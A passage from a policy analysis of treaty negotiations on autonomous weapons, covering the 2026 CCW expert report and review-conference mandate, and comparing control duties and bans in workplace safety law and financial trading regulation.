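Human Rights Watch argues that a treaty needs prohibitions as well as a duty to keep humans in control, because the duty alone does not make a lack of control unlawful. This argument is wrong if the duty is binding, because requiring control is equivalent to banning uncontrolled use.

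The argument is stronger against the drafts that governments have discussed. Suppose the brigade sends its drones into an empty desert valley with no limit on area or duration and nobody watching, and they destroy ten tanks and nothing else. The drones are capable of lawful use, they attacked no civilians, and the state can say that with no civilians nearby it could foresee the effects well enough. Paragraph 7 recommends the missing limits but doesn't require them, so the state has broken no clear rule even though nobody was in control.

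Either a ban or changing "should" to "must" in paragraph 7 would close this gap. A ban is more useful in two other ways. It can apply from the first prototype of a weapon that nobody could control, whereas a duty that covers only the use of force does not apply while a state builds and stockpiles the weapon. Precautions that satisfy a duty of conduct would also be no defence under a ban.

A ban on weapons that inherently cannot be controlled brings back the dispute over what counts as "meaningful" control, because a government can nearly always claim that a well-trained operator could control its weapon. The ban on targeting people avoids that dispute, and the Red Cross has proposed wording for it.

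The ICRC's August paper, *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons whose target profile represents people, including those triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact". That phrase follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine. An inspector could check what the weapon's software looks for, as with a mine's trigger, but an army might change the target profile from tanks to soldiers with a software update.

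The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, since some of those people will be wounded or surrendering. It also worries that police forces and armed groups would acquire the weapons, a concern that would remain even if the weapons became very accurate. Russia, by contrast, expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm. Neither Russia's statement nor the ICRC's paper includes measured error rates, so the dispute about accuracy remains open.

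For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wants to restrict targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude, in the ICRC's example, a civilian bus that temporarily carries troops. A drone that has learned to treat the bus as a target may strike it after it has gone back to carrying civilians, whereas a tank does not lose its military character. The December draft included a version of this restriction in paragraph 7, but it was gone by August.

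### The September 2026 report

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report's description of an autonomous weapon is one of its firmer parts. It excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and time, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on UN documents.

Hours before the adoption, according to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch explained that the experts understood "is capable of" to govern the whole description, and that a system's purpose or primary function does not matter. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them. This reading closes a loophole that the words "primarily designed" left in the 1996 landmine protocol, so a manufacturer cannot take a drone out of the description by calling its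 autonomous mode a backup.

He also explained the exclusion for targets that people choose, which extends to a "specific group of targets". Drones fall outside the description if the commander picks out six particular tanks at a bridge and decides when to strike. They fall inside it if the commander tells them to attack any tank in the valley, because they then decide which tanks to attack. Whether the description covers a drone therefore depends partly on what the weapon can do and partly on what the commander has decided, so the same drone could be covered on one mission and not on the next.

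The report kept the control tier but shortened it. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, it asks states to operate the weapons under responsible human command, place suitable limits on the scale, targets, duration and area of an operation, and, as far as they can, make deactivation possible. The qualification on deactivation resembles the "feasible" precautions in the landmine protocol. The report also asks for measures against automation bias and affirms that responsibility for using the weapons cannot pass to machines.

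The word "meaningful" had dropped out well before September, and campaigners noticed. One of the side events that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists for the September session had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. The word order also seems to have changed, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". This may be harmless, but "human" now describes only the judgment, which leaves room to argue that a machine could supply some of the control. Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise control and judgment "directly or indirectly".

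A week after the adoption, at a meeting to prepare the November conference, several governments described what the experts had removed. The transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* gives their statements:

- Brazil regretted the loss of the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, which was paragraph 2 of the December bans.
- Brazil, Mexico and Cuba missed requirements that the weapons be predictable and their actions traceable. Brazil believed that every earlier draft had contained these. The December draft did not use the words, but the July 2026 draft did.
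- France listed the legal review of modified weapons among the missing elements, along with limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters.
- Cuba also missed the ethical considerations.

The limit on mission parameters may have been removed very late, because Türkiye was still commenting on a paragraph about them on the last afternoon. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, blames those two governments for weakening the report. Løvold supports a treaty, but the complaints from Austria, Brazil and Mexico also suggest that the report was weakened.

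The losses affected both tiers. The ban on unpredictable weapons was the prohibition that most directly addressed autonomy, and an overseer has little basis for judging an unpredictable weapon's attack in advance. A weapon that rewrites its own mission could undo every limit its commander has set. The old gap in reviews of updated software also remains.

Governments disagree about whether the report still has two tiers. Spain and France said that it does, while Cuba regretted that it does not. Both descriptions are defensible, because the report contains prohibitions and regulations, but the remaining prohibitions largely restate what IHL already forbids.

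### Türkiye's reading of the control language

Before the report was adopted, Türkiye set out its terms for accepting it. Its delegate said, according to the United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL". On this reading, they do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye takes "must" in the text to describe obligations that a state already has. This would apply to legal reviews, which the December draft only recommended and the later text apparently made a "must". Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that makes such reviews compulsory, so it does not accept that treaty's duties through the report.

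One state's interpretation does not bind the others, and the report creates no legal obligations. Türkiye's point about constant control is also close to what Moyes meant. But if Türkiye's reading is right, the control tier adds nothing to armies' existing obligations. An army that let its drones roam without supervision would be acting unlawfully only if it broke an older rule, such as the duty to take precautions to protect civilians.

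The ICRC wants a treaty, yet it and a government that wants no new law both read the text as leaving the law roughly where it was. 日本時事新聞 describes a later working paper in which the ICRC observed that the experts had failed to agree on the content of prohibitions and restrictions and had merely confirmed general principles of IHL.

### What governments want from a rule

Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with IHL. At the September preparatory meeting, its delegate argued that states should choose the "specific forms and methods" of control themselves, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. This is partly reasonable, because a submarine and a guard post need different controls. But if each state also decides how much control is enough, outsiders cannot show that a state has too little.

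The United States praised the report for explaining how control and human judgment support compliance with IHL, and asked for more work on how the existing rules apply. Before the November conference, it argued for a non-binding instrument, which states could revise as technology and military practice change and could apply without waiting for ratification. It also argued in its paper that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

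Austria wants a binding treaty that draws a line "between the acceptable and the unacceptable". Its delegate argued that without one, countries will interpret the law in different ways, which will undermine it. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch also want a treaty, but they would ban more than the September text does.

China's position is harder to classify. In September it welcomed the report and asked for a new mandate that everyone could accept. In a 2022 working paper it had supported banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defined them by strict criteria, including no human intervention during the whole process and no way to stop the weapon once it starts. A ban drafted that way would not cover a drone that its operator could switch off. China thus supports a form of the two-tier approach, but the ban in its upper tier might apply to hardly any real weapons.

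Singapore also wants binding rules but objects to moving too quickly, because it doubts that a treaty would work if the states most able to build autonomous weapons stayed outside it. India opposes stigmatising new technology and asked for more time to deliberate. Mexico and New Zealand replied, in effect, that the experts had already identified the disagreements and that another round of discussion would not resolve them.

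Support for negotiations has nevertheless grown. At the expert talks, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text in September 2025, and more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By the middle of the November conference, the campaign had a higher count, according to the title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging CCW members to start negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The General Assembly, unlike the CCW, can pass a resolution by majority.

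### The November 2026 mandate

Governments brought competing plans to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The table compares these plans with the US proposal and the outcome.

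| Plan | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day, and the members never adopted one. A clear majority supported Schialer's plan early in the week, but by Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark text that delegations still dispute. On Friday the drafters tried a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

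At about two on Saturday morning, the draft mandate on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". According to Løvold, Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the second phrase was gone. The mandate therefore does not commit the experts to either tier.

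The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a legally binding instrument. The title of its statement two days earlier, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), still contained the older phrase "meaningful human control", which the governments had abandoned.

The new mandate goes further than the one from 2023, when members asked the experts for "a set of elements of an instrument" (UNODA, 2025). The experts must now draft the instrument itself. 日本時事新聞 reports that it is to specify the principles and requirements of IHL that apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. The experts will also consider whether the law needs further development, so new bans or duties could return. The conference endorsed the September elements as the basis for the work.

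The experts next meet on 1 March 2027. In 2028 they must recommend a legal form for the text, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. They will decide by consensus, so any member can block that recommendation.

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must now pursue them outside the CCW, as the landmine campaigners did. A majority there could write both tiers in firm language and restore the ban on unpredictable weapons. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States and Russia, which can keep the word "should" in the control measures within the CCW, have given little reason to expect that they would join.

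## What does workplace safety law show?

Workplace safety law combines broad duties with specific bans, much as the two-tier approach would for weapons. Unlike the Geneva texts, it is binding, and courts enforce it. Injuries at work are also common enough that counting them gives some evidence of what the law achieves.

### Britain's broad duty

Until 1974 Britain regulated safety mainly through detailed rules for particular workplaces and machines. In 1970 the government asked a committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, to review them. According to History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens*, the committee's 1972 report counted nine main groups of statutes with nearly 500 sets of regulations under them. New regulations had recently taken five years on average to go from first draft to law, and one had taken fifteen. *Risk, Responsibility and Robens* (Sirrs, 2016)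 points out that the rules also left some 5 to 8 million workers uncovered.

Robens wanted fewer rules and more self-regulation by employers and workers. The shortage of inspectors was one argument for this. In the parliamentary debate *Safety and Health at Work*, recorded in Hansard, a speaker noted that the Chief Inspector of Factories had 638 inspectors for 198,000 factories. That is about 310 factories per inspector, which would take well over a year to visit at one per working day.

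Critics thought Robens was too trusting. The writer Patrick Kinnersly called it a "dangerous myth" that accidents would disappear if everyone pulled together, according to HSM's *Lesson in safety* (2022). The criticism has some merit, because a guard that slows a machine protects the worker but costs the employer money.

The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* followed Robens's approach. It requires employers to ensure the health and safety of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and to protect other people their work may endanger. The duty applies whatever type of machine is used, so it covered industrial robots before most factories had any. Ministers can add specific regulations under the Act, including bans.

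The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of an underground road gave way. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a legal charity's summary, the Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make these roads secure unless they could prove that this was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it. The owner is excused only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

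Suppose a warehouse runs driverless forklifts, and better sensors would cost £15,000 a year and prevent £10,000 of expected harm a year. An ordinary cost-benefit test would excuse the firm from fitting them. The Edwards test probably would not, because £15,000 is not grossly more than £10,000. If the sensors cost £500,000 a year, the firm would have a good defence. The Act sets no ratio, so firms have to find the limit from guidance and court decisions. This vagueness is a drawback of a duty that can cover new machines without a new statute.

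### Who has to prove what

Section 40 of the Act makes the accused prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. When an MP asked the government to put this burden on the prosecution instead, the minister, Harold Walker, refused, reasoning that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, 1975). An employer also usually knows more than a prosecutor about its own machines and what it would cost to change them.

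The prosecution need only prove that the state of affairs at work created a risk of injury, without identifying specific failings, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Defence of reasonable practicability*. The Court of Appeal upheld the reversed burden of proof in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* in 2002. Crown Courts had previously disagreed about it, according to CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*. The rule is a serious departure from the presumption of innocence, and it has become harder to defend since 2008, when Parliament made prison a possible penalty for most of these offences.

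The United States also has a broad duty, but there the regulator carries the burden. Under the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, employers must keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses the clause mainly where it has no specific standard. It must prove four things:

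- the workplace contained a hazard;
- the employer or its industry recognized the hazard;
- the hazard was likely to cause death or serious harm;
- a feasible measure would have removed the hazard or materially reduced it.

If one of the warehouse's forklifts nearly crushes someone, a British prosecutor can start by pointing to the risk, and the firm must then explain why it didn't do more. In the United States, OSHA would have to name a measure the firm should have taken and show that it was feasible. In *National Realty* (1973), a construction foreman had died while riding on the side of a loader. The company had a policy against such rides, and a federal appeals court held that the government had not shown what else the company should have done.

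The limit to "recognized" hazards could be a problem for AI, because a system may fail in a way that nobody in the industry has seen. OSHA can sometimes use an employer's own documents to show that the employer knew of a hazard. When it penalised SeaWorld after a killer whale killed a trainer in 2010, it relied partly on the company's safety training and incident reports. But if records make a firm easier to penalise, some firms will keep fewer of them. The British rule gives employers the opposite incentive, because a firm that has to prove its precautions needs the records. Legislators also have to choose who bears the burden of proof in AI enforcement.

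### Do the duties reduce injuries?

Deaths at work in Britain have fallen a long way since 1974. Elliott and Appleby, in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, report a fall from more than 650 a year to below 200. HSM's article gives a larger fall, from over 1,000 in the early 1970s to about a tenth of that. But Britain also lost most of its coal mines and much of its heavy industry in those decades, so deaths would have fallen even without the Act. Elliott and Appleby give the Act much of the credit while accepting that other trends contributed, and the totals don't separate the Act's effect from theirs.

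A California study gives better evidence, though about inspections rather than the wording of the law. Inspectors often go where accidents have already happened, and injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would credit the inspector with some of that fall. Comparing inspected firms with other firms is also misleading, because the inspected firms were more dangerous to begin with. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that even studies that match or statistically adjust the two groups can be highly inaccurate.

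California's regulator chose some workplaces for inspection at random, which avoids most of this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. Costs may have fallen more than injuries because the inspections prevented some of the worst injuries, but a few expensive claims can also change the cost figure a lot.

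The researchers found no effect on sales, credit ratings, employment, wages or firm survival. In 2023 the same three researchers published a similar analysis of federal inspections and again found about 9% fewer serious injuries, this time over five years.

This study is good evidence that checking compliance with safety rules makes workplaces safer. It does not show whether broad duties work better than bans, because the inspectors enforced a mixture of rules at every workplace. The study would also be hard to repeat for the worst AI accidents. It could detect a 9% change because workplace injuries are common, but 818 workplaces would produce almost no data on an accident that happens once a decade.

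### Removing a hazard before watching it

Safety engineers rank protective measures in a "hierarchy of controls". The usual version has five levels, shown here for the warehouse's forklifts and for the bank's payment agent from the first section.

| Level | Driverless forklifts | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Move the goods by conveyor, with no forklifts | Give the agent no power to make transfers |
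| Substitution | Use lighter, slower vehicles | Let the agent draft payments for the customer to send |
| Engineering controls | Fences, and sensors that stop the vehicle | A cap that the payment system enforces |
| Administrative controls | Training, warning signs, a person who watches | A member of staff who approves each transfer |
| Protective equipment | Helmets and steel-toed boots | Insurance, as a loose equivalent |

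The measures near the top of the ranking work even when people are tired, distracted or new to the job. The top level looks much like a capability ban. A duty to have someone watch an AI system is an administrative control, one level from the bottom. By this ranking, a legislature should require human supervision only after considering whether a technical limit could serve the same purpose.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, contains a shorter version of the ranking. Manufacturers must first eliminate hazards or minimise them by design, then add protective measures for the risks they cannot eliminate. Only after that may they rely on informing users about what remains. The regulation also directs designers to avoid monitoring that requires "lengthy concentration". Many proposals for human oversight of AI would require this kind of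 monitoring, and researchers have begun to run experiments on how well people do it.

The hierarchy of controls is a good guide to how reliable a safeguard is, but it is less useful for failures nobody anticipated. A cap of £500 per transfer will not stop an AI agent from sending a fraudster a hundred payments of £499, whereas an attentive clerk might notice after the third. Because nobody can list every way an AI system may fail, there is a case for keeping a person involved even if that person will miss many failures.

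People also bypass engineered protections. Bypassed safety systems were the largest single cause of the mechanical power press injuries in OSHA's records from 1994 to 2001, accounting for about a fifth of cases. A bank's staff could likewise raise the agent's cap because it slowed them down, so even a technical limit needs someone to check that it is still in place.

### Asbestos: from careful use to a ban

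Asbestos is a clear example of a ban replacing a control duty. Britain first tried to control the dust. Regulations from 1931 required asbestos factories to extract it, and stricter ones in 1969 covered many more workplaces. But much of the exposure happened later and elsewhere, when builders, plumbers and electricians cut or drilled into asbestos boards, often without knowing what they were. Inspectors could test a factory's ventilation, but nobody could supervise everyone who drilled into a ceiling over the following fifty years.

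Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in the mid-1980s and white asbestos in 1999. In recent years, mesothelioma, a cancer nearly always caused by asbestos, has still killed more than 2,000 people a year in Britain because it usually develops decades after exposure. The ban applies to new material and did not remove the asbestos already in buildings, so those who manage non-domestic buildings also have a duty to find it, record it and keep it from releasing fibres.

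Governments argued over the two forms of rule when Canada, then a large exporter of white asbestos, challenged a French ban at the World Trade Organization. Canada said "controlled use" would protect people well enough. In 2001 the judges disagreed. They accepted that France was entitled to halt the risk altogether, and doubted that controlled use could work in the building trade or among people doing repairs at home.

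In 1991 a US federal appeals court overturned most of the Environmental Protection Agency's 1989 ban on asbestos. The statute required the agency to choose the least burdensome rule that would give adequate protection, and the court held that the agency had not shown that milder rules would fail. A legislature that wants to let regulators ban an AI capability should therefore decide in advance whether regulators must first prove that supervision would not be enough.

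The argument about builders also applies to AI models that anyone can download, since the developer cannot supervise later users. The evidence from asbestos applies less well, because governments had decades of medical data and usable substitutes for most purposes by the time they banned it. They would have neither for a capability that no AI system has yet shown. If they waited for comparable evidence before banning it, comparable harm would already have occurred.

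### The presses that nobody could approve

A mechanical power press shapes metal by driving a heavy ram down into a die. The 1971 US standard required a person to start each stroke. The operator pressed two buttons too far apart for one hand, or used a foot control, often while wearing a harness that pulled the hands clear. This simple control duty ruled out a system already common in Europe, in which a light curtain starts the press when it senses that the danger zone is empty.

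OSHA came to believe that the automatic system was safer as well as faster. The buttons and harnesses tired the operators and did not protect anyone else nearby. In Oregon's compensation records, only about half of the workers injured by presses were machine operators. In 1988 OSHA therefore allowed light curtains to start presses, provided that an OSHA-approved outside body validated each system at installation and every year afterwards. The idea came from Sweden and Germany, where the government certified such equipment. OSHA expected the change to save industry at least $100 million a year.

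No outside body ever applied. OSHA (2004) reviewed the rule fifteen years later and found that two organisations had briefly shown interest and then lost it. Interlake Stamping in Ohio was the only company that could legally use the system, under a waiver it had held since 1976. OSHA had meant to permit the system when it wrote the 1988 rule as a conditional ban, but the rule in effect banned it for every other company.

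Industry experts gave OSHA the same explanations. A validator had to confirm that no single failure could injure anyone, but a press has only one brake, one clutch and one transmission, so no validator could honestly confirm this. Validators would also have risked being sued, as the manufacturer did. Testing laboratories were used to certifying one kind of product, such as hard hats, but this rule covered the press, the sensor, the controls and the installation together.

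Some workers may have lost fingers because of the delay, though the evidence is thin. Interlake's president reported no injuries with the system in 26 years. The highest injury rate in OSHA's review, from the government's occupational safety institute, is 6 to 7 amputations per 1,000 press workers, apparently per year. If Interlake had ten people on these presses, an ordinary firm of that size would average about 1.7 amputations in 26 years at that rate, and would have none nearly one time in five by luck (10 × 26 × 0.0065 ≈ 1.7, and e^−1.7 ≈ 0.18). The evidence is stronger because Sweden's safety board had also reported no accidents from the way the light curtain worked. From 1995 to 2000, employers reported 384 amputations on mechanical presses to OSHA.

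OSHA decided in 2004 to replace the standard with one close to the industry's own, which requires no outside validation. The Fabricator, a trade magazine, later reported that nobody had yet applied to be a validator and that OSHA was looking for a way to allow the system.

The same thing could happen to a law that forbids an AI system until an independent body certifies that people can control it. Such a law needs certifiers willing to accept the liability and a test that a good system can pass. Confirming that no single failure can cause harm would be at least as hard for a large neural network as for a press. Some supporters of a ban on superintelligence would be content with a condition that nobody can meet, but a legislature should impose such a condition only if it intends that result.

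### Supervising machines that move by themselves

The EU's Machinery Regulation contains a control duty written for autonomous machines. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended several AI rules in July 2026, did not change that date. It requires the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

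The warehouse's forklifts would count as autonomous mobile machinery. Where relevant, such machines must have a "supervisory function" that lets a person monitor them remotely. The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, and an alert when something dangerous or unforeseen requires intervention. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. The machine must be unable to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

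However, the regulation relies more on other safeguards than on the supervisor. It describes the supervisor's surveillance as "non permanent" and requires the machine to perform its safety functions by itself, even while a supervisor is giving it orders. The forklift must also work inside a protected enclosure or detect people and obstacles, and in some cases do both. If the supervisor looks away, the forklift should still stop for a pedestrian.

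Some clauses resemble those governments removed from the autonomous weapons text in September 2026. An autonomous machine may not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings in ways that could create a hazard, including while it learns. The regulation also defines a "substantial modification", which can be digital, so a software update that creates a new hazard and requires new guards can count as one. The duty to review new weapons has no such definition. But the regulation excludes weapons and machinery designed for military or police use. It also covers only products with moving parts or closely related equipment, so the bank's payment agent falls outside it.

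Manufacturers need an outside body to assess machine-learning components that perform safety functions and change their own behaviour. A similar condition failed for the American presses, but Europe already has a network of such bodies for other machinery. Where the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective fully, the machine must come as close to it as possible. This makes the rule less likely to become a ban by accident, but it also gives manufacturers more room to argue that a weak safeguard was the best available.

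An inspector can check much of this on the warehouse floor by switching off the supervisory function, or pushing a dummy into the forklifts' path, and seeing whether they stop. The inspector will find it much harder to establish whether the supervisor was paying attention on a given night.

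## What does financial supervision show?

Financial regulators have long dealt with software that acts too fast for people to supervise as it runs, so many of the control duties they impose require machines to enforce limits that people set in advance. Finance also has bans, and economists have measured the effects of one of them.

### The filter in front of the exchange

Only members can send orders to a US stock exchange, so everyone else trades through a broker. By 2010 some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier. In the loosest version, called "naked" or unfiltered access, nobody checked the orders before they arrived. The broker was legally responsible for the trades, even though it might not know about them.

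The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

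Under the rule, brokers must stop orders from reaching the exchange if they would exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit or look like errors. The broker must keep these checks under its "direct and exclusive control", so a hedge fund cannot raise its own limit. A broker may delegate some checks, but only to another registered broker that is better placed to make them. Each broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

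This is a control duty, but the broker controls only the limits, and no person has to approve individual trades. The SEC did not have to ban unfiltered access explicitly, because a broker that filters every order cannot offer it. Brokers could keep their fast customers if they added the filter.

The rule's weakness is that brokers choose the limits. It requires the limits to be "appropriate", so an inspector who thinks one is too high has to argue that it is inappropriate. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, still lists firms that set unreasonable limits, exempt some types of order from the checks, or let an exchange set the limits for them.

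### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), its order router still contained a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that told this function when a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function. In late July 2012 Knight installed new software on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function.

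When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders activated the old function on the eighth server. The function no longer registered when those orders had been filled, so it kept sending orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, and lost over $460 million.

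The account that collected these positions had a limit of $2 million. At that morning's average pace of roughly $2.5 million a second ($6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds), the positions would have passed the limit within the first second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders, and it lacked the automatic firm-wide limit that the market access rule required.

Knight had people watching, but they reacted too slowly. Senior staff saw the positions build up at the opening on a monitor that did not display the limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, and the firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too.

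An inspector who visited in early July could not have found the missed server, because the installation had not begun. The SEC thinks a second technician's check could have caught it. But the missing limit was there to be found for months. An inspector could have asked Knight to show what would happen when the firm reached its capital limit, and the answer was nothing. There were other signs:

- Until July 2012 Knight's written description of its controls left out a trading desk that had recently made erroneous trades.
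- In October 2011 that desk had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send erroneous orders.
- From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails naming the old function as disabled. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Knight had assessed its own compliance in 2011 and concluded that it met the rule. It had mainly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, so the assessment could not reveal a missing one. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, because of a drafting error he did not notice.

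Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the firm lost on the trades. Brokers therefore have a strong reason to control their algorithms even if they expect small fines, because they bear much of the damage themselves. An AI developer whose system harms strangers may have less reason to be careful.

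### The EU's trading controls

EU rules for algorithmic trading are more specific. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every exchange they use. For this to work, a firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise each substantial update to an algorithm, and risk staff must have enough authority to challenge the traders.

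The text the European Commission (2016) adopted also requires alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. At Knight's average pace, the router would have made about 7,400 trades in those five seconds. If someone had then taken a minute to stop the router, the loss would have been around $11 million instead of $460 million, assuming it grew evenly.

Another control in the same text, the execution throttle, automatically switches the trading system off after a set number of repeated executions, and the system stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. An inattentive supervisor therefore only delays the restart, whereas with a kill switch the algorithm would keep running. This makes the throttle a good model for AI agents that repeat an action many times, such as the bank's payment agent, but it is less useful where one action can do all the harm.

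Every year the firm's risk managers must assess its algorithms, governance and controls and write a validation report. Internal auditors, if the firm has them, check the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must also test its systems at twice the heaviest load of the past six months. These requirements are more demanding than the review Knight carried out, but employees still do the work, and the firm still sets most of the limits.

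In London in 2022, a warning failed to stop a mistaken trade. A Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The trader had the information and the power to stop, but overrode a pop-up alert. The bank's controls blocked most of the basket, but $1.4 billion of shares were sold before the trader cancelled the rest. The FCA, which fined the bank in 2024, found that the trader could dismiss the alert without scrolling through all its warnings.

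Nordic share prices plunged that day, and the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, later examined how firms run their pre-trade controls, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. ESMA (2026) published its advice to national supervisors in February. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the advice treats "hard blocks", which stop an order automatically, as mandatory and recommends adding "soft blocks", which only warn the trader.

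The EU wrote these duties before AI was common in trading, but they cover it because they apply to any computer algorithm that determines part of an order. ESMA's non-binding briefing adds that firms should consider AI in their yearly assessments and that their algorithms should be explainable, though CMS points out that many AI tools may not be explainable. A firm could comply with every limit on price and volume while using a model that none of its staff understand.

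### A ban that depends on purpose

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress banned banks from proprietary trading, which is trading for their own profit rather than to serve customers. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, had proposed the ban because he objected to speculation by banks with government support. The main prohibition in the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions on proprietary trading and certain relationships with hedge funds* (2011) is a single sentence, but it has exceptions for activities such as market making, in which a bank buys from some customers and sells to others.

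Suppose a bank buys a company's bonds. If a pension fund wants to sell them and the bank expects other customers to want them, the bank is making a market. If its trader is buying only because he or she expects the price to rise, the purchase may be illegal. The two purchases look the same, so the ban depends on the bank's purpose. The eCFR's *Prohibition on proprietary trading* covers accounts that a bank uses "principally for the purpose of short-term resale" or to profit from short-term price movements.

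Regulators cannot see a trader's purpose, so in 2013 they presumed that any position a bank held for fewer than 60 days was for its trading account, unless the bank showed otherwise. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2019) says banks could rebut this presumption in theory but not in practice. The ban therefore covered most of a bank's trading on its own account, and the bank had to justify that trading under an exception.

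The regulators also collected metrics on how long a desk had held its stock of securities and how its trades with customers compared with its other trades. A desk that makes 950 of its 1,000 trades with customers looks like a market maker, while one that makes 300 with customers has to explain its trading. These metrics serve the same purpose as the "types and quantities" test for chemicals.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Volcker Rule* (2014) describes further measures against evasion, including compliance programmes with ongoing management involvement and records for each exception a bank used. The ban thus came with a large control duty. In 2017, the Federal Reserve fined Deutsche Bank $19.7 million under the rule for an inadequate compliance programme, not for a particular forbidden trade.

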